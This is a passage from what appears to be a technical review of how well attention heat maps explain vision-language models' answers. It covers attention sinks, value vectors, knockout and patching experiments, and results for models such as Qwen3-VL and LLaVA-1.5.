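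*The detail was present, but attention didn't pass it on.* A head can put a large weight on the fifth leg and pass on only that it is brown, or that it is a leg. The number would then be decodable at the image tokens but not from the attention outputs at the answer position. Swapping the value vectors at the bright patch for those from a four-legged version of the picture, with the attention weights held fixed, would not change the answer. The classifier on the last layer doesn't settle this, because Vo and colleagues trained it on hidden states averaged over positions. It shows that the count survived somewhere in the sequence, possibly only at the image tokens.

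*The detail reached the answer position, but prior knowledge outweighed it.* The model may have evidence of five legs at the answer position and still favour "four", because dogs have four legs. If so, "five" should be more probable than it was for the unedited picture, though still not the top answer, and disabling whatever supplies the prior knowledge should change the answer to "five". By the strict definition, the fifth leg was not read out, even though its content reached the answer position, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

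Behavioural evidence shows that prior knowledge affects the models' answers. Alzahrani and colleagues found that 77% of the wrong answers on edited images were the usual count, and that blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues tested proprietary models on seven kinds of image and found that removing the background raised accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. According to *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B score 0% on the edited animals but close to 100% on a companion set of animal-counting questions without the bias. Training on simple drawn figures with varying numbers of legs raised their scores on the edited animals to between 22% and 35%.

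Errors can cluster on the usual number even when a model can't count, because a model that recognises a dog but has no usable count of its legs would do best to guess four. Alzahrani and colleagues argue instead that if the models simply couldn't count, their errors would spread over many numbers. The clustering therefore fits equally well with missing visual detail, a failure to pass that detail on to where the answer is formed, or a correct count that got there but was overridden by the usual number.

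*The map was misread.* The legs may be bright because they stand out against the grass, or because the person who drew the map chose a layer where they happen to be bright. No single layer is the obvious choice. Wu and colleagues found that the layer in which Qwen3-VL-8B attended most strongly to the correct region varied between samples, and the most common one ranked first in only 19.3% of them. A control map, made by asking about the dog's collar instead, would help. If the legs are just as bright in that map, their brightness has nothing to do with counting.

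### A causal test of prior knowledge

Of these explanations, the one about prior knowledge has been tested most directly. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used 469 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered well about the pictures, but their accuracy on usual colours fell to between 18% and 56% because they often reported the colour in the picture.

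For the causal analysis, the researchers kept only the cases where a model answered "blue" to one question and "red" to the other. They ran the model on both questions with the same picture, then copied the output of one attention head at the final position from one run into the other. If this moved the answer towards the other run's answer, the head's output helps determine whether the model answers from the picture or from memory. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect in either direction, and most of these were in the second half of the network.

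They then set to zero the final-position outputs of all the heads that had pushed the answer towards that of the other run. When the question was about the usual colour, 68 to 96% of the answers changed from "red" to "blue". When the question was about the picture, only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers changed. This clearly shows that the colour in the picture was available to the model even while it answered "red", but was outweighed by the effect of a small group of heads.

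The asymmetry is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the two questions differ in wording as well as in what they ask for. When Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, disabling those heads changed 1.8 to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. They also repeated the original test on stranger images, such as a snowplow clearing sand, with only 17 to 33 usable examples per model. Disabling the heads flipped 38 to 59% of the answers based on prior knowledge and 4 to 14% of the answers based on the image. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

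They also measured how much of their attention the important heads gave to the image. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, this share was larger when the question was about the picture, by 0.19 to 0.24 on average. In PaliGemma, it was between 0.5 and 0.9 under both questions, with almost no difference on average, yet disabling the heads had just as large an effect. The content those heads picked up did change, but the amount of attention they gave the image would not have shown whether PaliGemma was about to answer from the picture or from memory. These figures are totals over the whole image, so the attention could still have moved from one part of it to another.

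The experiment asks for prior knowledge, so the model is right to ignore the picture, whereas a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs ignores a picture it was asked about. The finding that these models follow the image by default makes the miscounting harder to explain by prior knowledge alone. Colour is easy to perceive and a number of legs is not, so the models may follow the image when its signal is clear and rely on prior knowledge when the signal is weak, as it may be for the legs. Applying the same method to the dog would help test this. If disabling the heads that supply "four" makes the model answer "five", the correct count was available but prior knowledge outweighed it. If the model instead answers "three" or "six" as often as "five", the correct count was probably never available.

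## The weight of attention and the content it carries

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog and its attention map is bright on the legs, the attention may have carried information other than the count. Testing what information it carried therefore requires examining the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

### A worked example

Suppose the mug on the breakfast table is red and the user asks what colour it is. At the final position, one attention head gives a weight of 0.70 to token A, a patch of bare wall, and 0.20 to token B, which is on the mug. After multiplication by the head's output matrix, A's value vector has length 0.05 and B's has length 2. Each token contributes its weight times this vector, so A's contribution has length 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 and B's has length 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. B therefore contributes more than eleven times as much as A, even though A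 is three and a half times as bright on the attention map.

Length measures how much a token adds to the output, but not which answer the addition favours. For that, let $d$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction that favours "red" over "blue". One way to get it is to subtract the vector for "blue" in the model's output layer from the vector for "red" and rescale the result. The head's push towards "red" is then

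$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot d)$$

where $v_j \cdot d$ is the component of token $j$'s value vector along $d$. Add a third token, C, on a blue napkin:

| Token | Weight | Component towards "red" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, bare wall | 0.70 | between −0.05 and +0.05 | between −0.035 and +0.035 |
| B, mug | 0.20 | +1.5 | +0.30 |
| C, blue napkin | 0.05 | −8 | −0.40 |

If the remaining 0.05 of the weight goes to tokens that favour neither colour, the total is between −0.135 and −0.065, and the head pushes towards "blue". The token that determines this result has a fourteenth of A's weight and would be nearly invisible on the map.

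These numbers are invented, C's value vector is deliberately extreme, and the example covers only one head. Other heads may contribute in the opposite direction, which is why head attribution extends the sum to all of them, and later layers transform whatever this head adds. But the arithmetic applies to any attention head, and it shows that a map can mislead because a bright token can contribute almost nothing, or because a token can contribute a great deal against the model's answer.

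### Contributions against the answer

The 2022 faithfulness violation test by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how common the second problem is in older models. When they removed only the feature with the largest attention weight, the model's confidence in its original answer rose in 40% of cases on the VQA 2.0 dataset.

The 40% probably includes both features that counted against the answer and features that did very little, because removing a feature with almost no effect, like token A, should raise the confidence about as often as it lowers it. In both cases, the feature with the most attention was a poor guide to what supported the answer.

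Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector doesn't solve this, because lengths can't be negative either. In two of the models, the top feature chosen this way also counted against the answer in roughly 40% of cases. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a score that can be negative, and on VQA 2.0 the sign of that score was wrong in 6% of cases. The rate was 27% with only the gradient's sign and 25% with only its size, so both the sign and the size helped.

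### Image tokens that attract attention and pass on little

Visual attention sinks are the clearest real counterpart to token A. *See What You Are Told* found that in LLaVA-1.5, the same few patches, most of them in the background, received high attention whether the word at the query position was "knife" or "cup".

The hidden states of these tokens have extremely large values in a few fixed components. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, these are components 1415 and 2533, and the same two are extreme at the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token is a well-known sink in language models, which give it a great deal of attention although it has almost no meaning. The researchers could therefore detect sinks without looking at attention. For a hidden state $x$ with $D$ components and the set $S$ of sink components, they computed

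$$\phi(x) = \max_{s \in S} \frac{|x_s|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{n=1}^{D} x_n^2}}$$

and called a token a sink if $\phi(x)$ was at least 20, meaning that one of these components was at least 20 times the typical size.

Stopping the text positions from attending to the visual sinks barely changed the model's scores, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered them considerably. The sinks' contribution vectors, calculated as attention weight times transformed value vector, were also much shorter than those of other image tokens, so high attention to a sink does not mean that the model used much content from it.

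The researchers tried redirecting this attention in heads that already gave the image substantial attention, most of it outside the sinks. They moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to the image tokens that were not sinks. Scores rose on every benchmark they tried, though often only slightly. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 went from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, and from 58.2 to 58.6 on TextVQA. But when they did this in all heads, the model could no longer produce usable answers. Sinks may therefore be useful because they pass on so little, which lets a head add almost nothing when no other token is relevant.

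### Sinks with borrowed attention

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, asked what makes an image token become a sink. They tested ten open models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral) on the high-resolution images of V\*. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lay outside the annotated box around the object the question asked about. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image at the layer where their share was highest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four of the roughly 3,300 tokens in each image were sinks, and together they received 66% of the attention on the image at that layer.

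The share of image attention that goes to sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and the share was 2% in the first and 24% in the second.

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues propose concerns the keys. Each model has a text sink, the text position that draws the most attention from the question. In most of the models it is one of the first few tokens. Its key matches nearly every query, whatever the query is about. If an image token's key points in the same direction, it will match nearly every query too. To measure this, they subtracted the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both keys and took the cosine of the angle between them:

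$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\|k_j - \bar{k}\|\,\|k_t - \bar{k}\|}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$ and $k_t$ is the key of the text sink. This cosine separated sinks from other image tokens with an AUROC of at least 99% in all seven models. Extreme components of the kind described in *See What You Are Told* increase the overall length of the hidden state. That length also separated sinks well in the Qwen3-VL, InternVL and Pixtral models with sinks, but its AUROC was 25% in one Gemma-4 model, which is worse than chance.

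Even a correlation this strong might not be causal, so they changed the keys directly in four of the models. Removing the text-sink direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of the attention on the image to zero, while removing a random direction barely changed it. (In Pixtral, whose image keys are all offset from zero in this direction, they instead moved the sinks' keys to the median image key.) They also gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, and those tokens then received 91 to 97% of the attention on the image. This is strong evidence that the direction of the key causes the attention.

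### The key edit

The same operation gives a way to clean an attention map. In each layer, Zhang and colleagues took the image tokens whose cosine with the text sink was above 0.5, and moved each key along the text-sink direction $\hat{u}$ until it matched the median image key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - \operatorname{median}_{m}(k_m \cdot \hat{u})\right)\hat{u}$$

where $m$ runs over the image tokens. They left a layer alone if more than 2% of its image tokens passed the threshold. The edit doesn't touch queries or value vectors, so a token keeps its content and loses only its general attraction. In the four models with sinks whose layers can all attend to the whole input, the results on V\* were:

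| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended image token in the object's box | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Same answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 97% |

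Accuracy changed by at most three points. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never on the object in question, and afterwards it was there in 16 to 72% of images. The object gained no attention, but it now had the most in the image because the image sinks had lost theirs. Their attention went back to the text sink, which is why Zhang and colleagues call it borrowed.

The value vectors explain why the answers stayed the same. In these four models, an image sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens, and it points in much the same direction as the text sink's (a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8). Moving attention between the two sinks therefore changes the output very little. At the layer where image sinks were strongest, they held 29 to 77% of the attention on the image, but their combined contribution was only 3 to 16% as long as the head's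 full output.

The contrast is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the first percentage is a share of the attention on the image, while the second compares the sinks with everything the head gathers, including from text. The text sink alone receives around half of the attention from the question in these models, so the visual sinks' share of all attention is well below 29 to 77%. The short value vectors and the unchanged answers are better evidence that these sinks carry little content.

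This is a serious problem for anyone reading a heat map, because the raw and edited maps would suggest different sources for what is nearly always the same answer. But the zeros in the table depend on the choice of layers. At its best layer, the unedited map already had its brightest token on the object in 80% of images for Qwen3-VL-8B, 82% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 62% for InternVL3.5-8B. Only Pixtral had no layer where this worked. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the map locates objects best around the middle of the network and stops locating them once the sinks dominate. This fits the earlier finding that some layers and heads locate objects well while averages over many of them do not.

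Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, deleting from the map every token with more than 100 times an equal share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over the upper half of the layers, the brightest remaining token was on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit. In the three models with few or no sinks, deletion made the maps worse because extreme brightness alone doesn't identify a sink, and between 25% and 86% of the deleted tokens were on the object.

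The generic-prompt correction that *MLLMs Know Where to Look* tested on older models is safer in principle, because it should suppress most of the sinks in the later layers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, the sets of sinks in those layers overlapped by 73 to 92%.

The key edit itself reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on V\* from 68% to 61%, apparently because it created a new sink in the second layer. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided the loss by leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited.

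### The Gemma-4 exception

Gemma-4's maps look much the same, but its sinks behave differently. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each position can attend only to a limited number of the tokens before it. When a large image separates the start of the text from the question, the question can't attend to the text sink in those layers. A few image tokens then receive 63 to 81% of the attention on the image.

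Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the images until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. In these layers, the share of the question's attention that went to the image fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and 37–49% went to the text before the image. Shrinking also makes the images coarser, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the prompt inside the window. Still, the shift is what we would expect if image tokens had been acting as a sink in place of the missing text sink.

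Unlike the other sinks, these sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Their combined contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the full attention output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. In the smallest model, removing the sinks' contribution left an output almost perpendicular to the original. The key edit also did not clean the map, and on V\* it changed the 12-billion-parameter model's output far more than any other model's.

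Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 reads its image sinks. Their measurements clearly show that the sinks affect the output. It is less certain that the sinks carry information about the picture, because a long vector that is nearly the same for every image would affect the output just as much. On one of two other image sets, the edit barely changed Gemma-4's output, and they couldn't explain the difference. Swapping the sinks' value vectors between two pictures would help settle whether the sinks carry information about the picture.

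### Sinks that carry the whole scene

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some sinks do carry useful content. They distinguish sinks that arise in the language model from those that arise earlier, in the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5, most image tokens leave the encoder with a vector length below 60, but three to five per image have a length above 100. The language model gives these tokens about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens. Their extreme values are in components 982, 2494 and 3263, while those of the sinks in *See What You Are Told* are in 1415 and 2533, so a search for extreme values in 1415 and 2533 would miss these tokens.

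Luo and colleagues examined what the encoder's sinks contain, using 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people. They blocked attention to the image tokens in the language model, so that the tokens couldn't exchange information there, and passed each token through all the layers to see which words it produced. The encoder's sinks mostly produced words for the main subject, such as "cat", and other image tokens did so far less often. Within the encoder, a sink's connections extended across the whole foreground or background, whereas an ordinary token's stayed close to its own patch.

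They then tested the model on 600 questions, giving it either only these sinks or only the other image tokens. GPT-4o had rated each question for how complex the image was and how much the question depended on the overall scene. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions about the whole scene in simple images. Leaving the sinks out improved its performance on questions about details in complex images.

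This is compatible with the results on borrowed attention, because the two papers largely describe different tokens. Zhang and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it gets 100 times an equal share of attention, while the encoder's sinks get seven times an equal share. But the finding shows another way a heat map can mislead. A bright patch of wall may be a token that contributes a great deal, but it may contribute the information that the picture contains a cat. The content premise would then hold, but the route premise would fail, because the content doesn't concern the bright patch.

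### Attention weights as a rough guide to content

Sinks are a small minority of image tokens. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making models faster by discarding image tokens, partly answers how well attention weights track the contributions of the other tokens. To measure a token's influence in a layer, the researchers blocked the last input position from attending to that token, recomputed the attention output and compared it with the original. This method accounts for the value vector, including its direction relative to the rest of the output, and each test requires computing only one layer.

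In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, they kept about 10 of the 576 image tokens from the middle layers onwards and compared ways of choosing them. The scores were:

| Tokens kept | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 85.9 | 62.0 | 58.2 | 31.2 |
| Highest attention from the last input position | 85.9 | 60.3 | 57.1 | 25.4 |
| Largest effect on the attention output | 86.1 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 31.9 |

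Choosing tokens by effect was better on all four benchmarks, but on three of them by a point or less. The gap was large only on MM-Vet, which requires longer answers. The comparison also slightly favours choosing by effect, since that method could adapt the layer and the number of tokens to each image, while choosing by attention always took ten tokens from layer 16. So in the middle layers of this model, attention from the last position is a fairly good guide to which tokens contribute.

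In the first layers, the amount of attention an image token receives is no guide to whether the model needs it to answer. When Fan and colleagues blocked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 1 and 2, the GQA score stayed at 62.0. In layers 9 to 15, the same procedure reduced the score to 54.1, whereas blocking the 10% with the least attention made no difference. The early layers do seem to need a target for their attention. Blocking all attention from the text to the image in the first two layers reduced the score to 57.4, but sending all of that attention to a single, randomly chosen image token restored it to 62.0. The model could therefore do without nearly all of the detail in an attention map drawn from these two layers.

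### Similar maps and different answers

If the content can change while the weights stay similar, a model should sometimes produce similar attention maps for two images but answer differently. Zhao, Tang and colleagues looked for such cases in medical scans (*Beyond Attention Maps*, 2026). Doctors often scan a patient before and after injecting a contrast agent, which makes many lesions easier to see. The two scans show the same anatomy, so researchers can ask a model the same question about both. Zhao and colleagues used CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of the brain and breast, and asked, for example, whether a marked region contained a lesion.

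They fine-tuned two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, and selected the questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan but correctly from the enhanced one. The attention maps for the two scans were similar. Excluding the black background, the average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.74 for brain and breast scans, where 1 means identical patterns.

They then exchanged parts of the computation between the two runs. In one experiment they took the attention weights on the image from one scan and kept the value vectors of the other, and in a second they did the reverse, each time in all layers. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

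| Model and scans | Enhanced weights into plain run | Enhanced values into plain run | Plain weights into enhanced run | Plain values into enhanced run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, liver | +22.4 | +37.6 | −8.0 | −24.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, brain | +15.8 | +26.6 | −6.9 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, breast | +14.7 | +41.7 | −13.2 | −25.0 |
| MedGemma, liver | +34.8 | +57.8 | −12.3 | −32.1 |
| MedGemma, brain | +22.3 | +46.2 | −11.5 | −22.5 |
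| MedGemma, breast | +21.2 | +54.6 | −9.2 | −32.5 |

Exchanging values had a larger effect than exchanging attention weights in all twelve comparisons, and also when Zhao and colleagues trained separate models for the two kinds of scan. On liver scans, the effect of exchanging values was still larger when they added noise to the attention weights during that exchange. With 50% noise, enhanced values raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 32.1 points, more than enhanced weights did without noise.

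The results fit the worked example well, but they are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The similarity of the maps is hard to interpret because the scans in each pair are aligned, show the same organs and come with the same question, so we would expect similar maps even if attention mattered a great deal. Sinks could also raise the similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 73% of the attention on the image at one layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. If sinks fall in the same places in both scans, the maps will be similar even if the rest of the attention differs. A useful baseline would be the similarity between maps for two different questions about one scan.

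The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The sample included only questions answered wrongly on the plain scan and correctly on the enhanced one, so disturbing the model could only raise accuracy on the plain scans and lower it on the enhanced scans. On a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Exchanging values might therefore have the larger effect because it disturbs the model more. Many of the answers may also have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives. In Qwen3-VL on liver scans, enhanced values raised the average probability of the correct answer by only 5.5 points, although accuracy rose by 37.6 points.

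Zhao and colleagues repeated the exchanges with Qwen3-VL on questions that it answered correctly from the plain scan and wrongly from the enhanced one. On the enhanced liver scans, inserting values from the plain scan raised accuracy by 36.8 points, and inserting its weights raised accuracy by 19.1. So the effect doesn't depend on the enhanced scan being the better source. But they again chose cases by which answer was wrong, so the result has the same weakness. The test with noisy weights doesn't remove this weakness, because the enhanced values were already in place. A better control would be to insert values from another patient's scan, altered to differ from the originals by the same amount, and count how often the answer became correct.

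Even if the ranking holds up, attention weights clearly matter in this experiment. Swapping them alone raised accuracy on the plain scans by 15 to 35 points, which would be surprising if the two maps were interchangeable. Swapping all the value vectors in every layer comes close to showing the model the other scan, since image content can pass through attention only in value vectors, so it is perhaps more surprising that this fixed only 27 to 58% of the wrong answers.

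The exchange also covered the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the decisive content came from the bright patches. A later experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained models on plain scans with guidance from enhanced value vectors, taken either from the most-attended positions or from the same number of random ones. On liver scans, accuracy was 0.2 to 2.8 points higher with the most-attended positions. This advantage is small, and it may reflect the training method as much as where the useful content lies.

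## The routes from the image to the answer

The route premise can fail even when a bright patch passes on a lot of content. Testing it requires finding which tokens hold the content about the donut and which positions that content passes through on its way to the answer.

### Where an object's content is held

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) studied the first question in LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They replaced chosen image tokens with the average image token from 50,000 other images and asked the model questions such as "What is on the bed?" They made this edit after the vision encoder had mixed information between patches, so it shows which tokens hold the content after that mixing.

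Replacing the tokens at the object's own position made a third of the right answers wrong. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well raised this to 87%. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect, but replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked highest made half the answers wrong. So a small object's content lies mostly in the tokens on and around it, extending at least one patch beyond its outline.

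Neo and colleagues also replaced the few tokens that have unusually long vectors, and only 3% of the answers became wrong. Luo and colleagues found that these tokens help with the overall scene but not with details.

They did find that, in late layers, the hidden states of some background tokens favoured number words, possibly a count of the apples elsewhere in the picture. Replacing those tokens at the input didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared. The language model had evidently added them itself, so a late hidden state at a patch's position can hold information that didn't come from that patch.

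### How attention knockout works

To find out which connections carry the content, researchers mostly use attention knockout. Suppose we want to know whether the final position needs to attend to the donut. The model computes its usual scores $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, and we add a mask before the softmax:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im} + M_{im})}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the link from } i \text{ to } j \text{ is blocked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

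The exponential of $-\infty$ is 0, so position $i$ gives the blocked tokens no weight. Decoders already hide later positions from earlier ones this way. We then run the model again with the mask and compare its answer, or the probability of that answer, with the original. Blocking a link in one layer leaves it open in the next, so researchers usually block it in several consecutive layers or in all of them.

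The softmax still makes the weights sum to 1. If the blocked tokens previously held a total weight of $b_i$, the others grow to

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - b_i}$$

Suppose the final position gave 0.20 of its attention weight to the donut, 0.30 to the rest of the image and 0.50 to the text. After the knockout, the rest of the image gets 0.375 and the text 0.625. The knockout removes the donut's content but also amplifies everything else by a quarter. If the blocked tokens had held 0.90 of the weight, everything else would have grown tenfold. (These factors are exact only in the first blocked layer, because the hidden states differ from then on.) A wrong answer after a knockout may therefore come from the amplification rather than the missing content.

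Mean ablation leaves the link open but replaces the information passing through it with an average, so the position can still attend to the image but receives nothing specific to this picture. Neo and colleagues replaced the object's tokens at the input, which removed its content from every route at once, whereas a knockout blocks only the chosen links.

In patching, a researcher runs the model on a second image with a different answer and copies some of the hidden states from that run into the run on the first image. If the model then gives the second image's answer, the copied states carried information that decides the answer. This result is more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes.

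### Direct and indirect routes in older models

Neo and colleagues also used knockout on LLaVA-1.5. When they stopped the final position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours in all layers, the model kept 67% of its performance. It kept 82% when they blocked this attention only in layers 15 to 24, and 99% when they blocked it only in layers 5 to 14. They concluded that the final position extracts information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

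The direct link matters, since closing it reduced performance by about a third, but replacing the same group of tokens had made 87% of the answers wrong. Much of the object's content must therefore also be able to reach the answer through the text or through other image tokens.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that the text tokens can hold much of the image's content. They gave InternVL2-76B, a far larger model than most in this literature, 80 photographs with the prompt "describe the image". They then blocked the generated words from attending to the image, so that image content could reach them only through the prompt tokens. Another language model compared the objects in the model's new description with those in its original description, and the researchers computed an F1 score, which falls when objects are missing or invented.

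The average F1 was 0.4. This is better than it sounds, because the judging model didn't list objects consistently, and even nearly unchanged descriptions scored only about 0.8. In one example, the model still described a pigeon but left out the bagel it was standing on.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the prompt's tokens from attending to the image and let the generated words attend to it freely, F1 fell to 0. They take this to confirm that the prompt's tokens hold an essential summary of the image. But the outputs they show are refusals, with an apology and a claim that the model can't describe images. Perhaps the blocking removed the information that there was an image at all.

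A second experiment is better evidence of what the prompt's tokens hold. Kaduri and colleagues kept the hidden states of the prompt "describe the image", discarded the image tokens, and asked new yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%. The model got 73.5% right on scenes and 70.0% on celebrities, but 46.7% on counts and on colours. It averaged 61.0% over ten kinds of question. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81.5%, close to the 84.8% it scored with the whole image. The prompt's tokens seem to hold the gist of the picture, while most details stay in the image tokens.

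The same paper has some of the best evidence in favour of heat maps. Kaduri and colleagues examined objects that disappeared from the description when the generated words had no direct access to the image, so naming these objects depended on that access. In the original runs, attention from the words naming such an object peaked on the object, or within one token of it, in up to 73% of cases in the middle layers. But the experiment blocked access to the whole image, so it doesn't show that the patch highlighted in the heat map was itself necessary.

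Another study found almost no direct route. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used four LLaVA models and six types of question from GQA, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" They blocked links in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B they found:

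| Blocked link | Where it mattered | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the final position to the image | Hardly anywhere | Slight, and only for one question type |
| From the final position to the question | Middle layers | Down by up to about 30% |
| From the question to the image | Layers 0 to 4 | Down by about 60% on average |
| From the question to the image | Around layer 10 | Down by about 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |

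They then divided the image into patches that contained the objects relevant to the question and patches that didn't. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the objects' patches caused most of the second. Zhang and colleagues infer that general information about the image moves to the question's tokens first, followed by details of the relevant objects, and that the result then moves to the final position. If so, an attention map drawn from the final position shows the wrong step, and the relevant map would be drawn from the question's tokens, around layer 10.

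The evidence for the second stage is more convincing than the evidence for the first. Some of the early drop may come from removing a harmless target for the question tokens' attention, as seemed to happen when Fan and colleagues blocked the first two layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

### Which route serves which task

Newer evidence suggests that the route depends on the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests Qwen3-VL-4B and repeats its main experiments on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. It uses both drawings of coloured shapes and photographs, and bases most of its conclusions on patching rather than knockout.

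Each test used one question and two images with different answers, both of which the model got right. For left and right, the second image was often a mirror image of the first. Salazar and colleagues ran the model on the first image, but in every layer they replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens with those from the second. The image tokens then supported one answer and the question's tokens the other. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer matched the question's tokens this often:

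| Task | Example | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is the person holding? | 0% | 3% |
| Spatial relation | Where is the cup in relation to the plate? | 98% | 91% |
| Location | Where is the cup in the image? | 0% | 90% |

The content appears to go straight from the image tokens to the final position when the model names an object, and through the question's tokens when it relates two objects. When the model gives the location of a single object, the content goes through the question's tokens for photographs but not for simple shapes. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains distractors, so the model may have to pick out the object before it can say where it is. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 all gave much the same results, but LLaVA-1.5 used the question's tokens for location even with simple shapes.

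They also patched one layer at a time, and measured how far the copied states moved the model towards the second image's answer $\tilde{y}$:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{second}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})}$$

A value of 0 means the copied states made no difference, and 1 means $\tilde{y}$ became as probable as in the second run. For spatial relations, copying the image tokens' states worked in the early layers but stopped working once the information had moved to the question's tokens. A map of the final position's attention in later layers may therefore be dark over both the cup and the plate, even though the model used information from both.

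Listing the possible answers in the prompt also changed the route, shifting recognition towards the question's tokens, but rephrasing the question without listing answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues named the possible answers in three of their six question types, which may be one reason they found so little direct flow.

### Backup routes

Salazar and colleagues then used knockout on the same tasks. For Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

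| Task | Final position can't attend to the image | Question can't attend to the image | Final position can't attend to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relation | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Location | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The first row is surprising because patching indicated that recognition uses the direct route, yet blocking that route did not impair it. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model switches to the question's tokens as a backup. To check whether these tokens hold enough information to answer, they gave the model an image of random noise and inserted the question's hidden states from a run on the real photograph. Among the allowed answers, the model ranked the right one first for 82% of the recognition questions and about 95% of the others.

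They warn that a knockout shows what a model can do without a link, not whether it normally uses that link. This applies to all three older studies. For example, Zhang and colleagues found no effect when they blocked the final position from the image, but the final position may still normally get information directly from the image.

A knockout may also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a route look necessary when the model doesn't normally use it. Patching again suggested that LLaVA-1.5 recognises shapes through the direct route. But blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image reduced accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. If the content doesn't normally go through those tokens, the block shouldn't have done so much damage. It may have disrupted the model more generally, as a knockout perhaps did when InternVL2 refused to describe pictures.

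Patching makes the image tokens and the question's tokens carry conflicting information, which never happens in ordinary use. It therefore shows only which tokens determine the answer when the two conflict, and both may contribute when they agree. Patching is still better evidence of normal use than a knockout, because it tests for a particular predicted answer and leaves every attention link in place.

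### Head attribution

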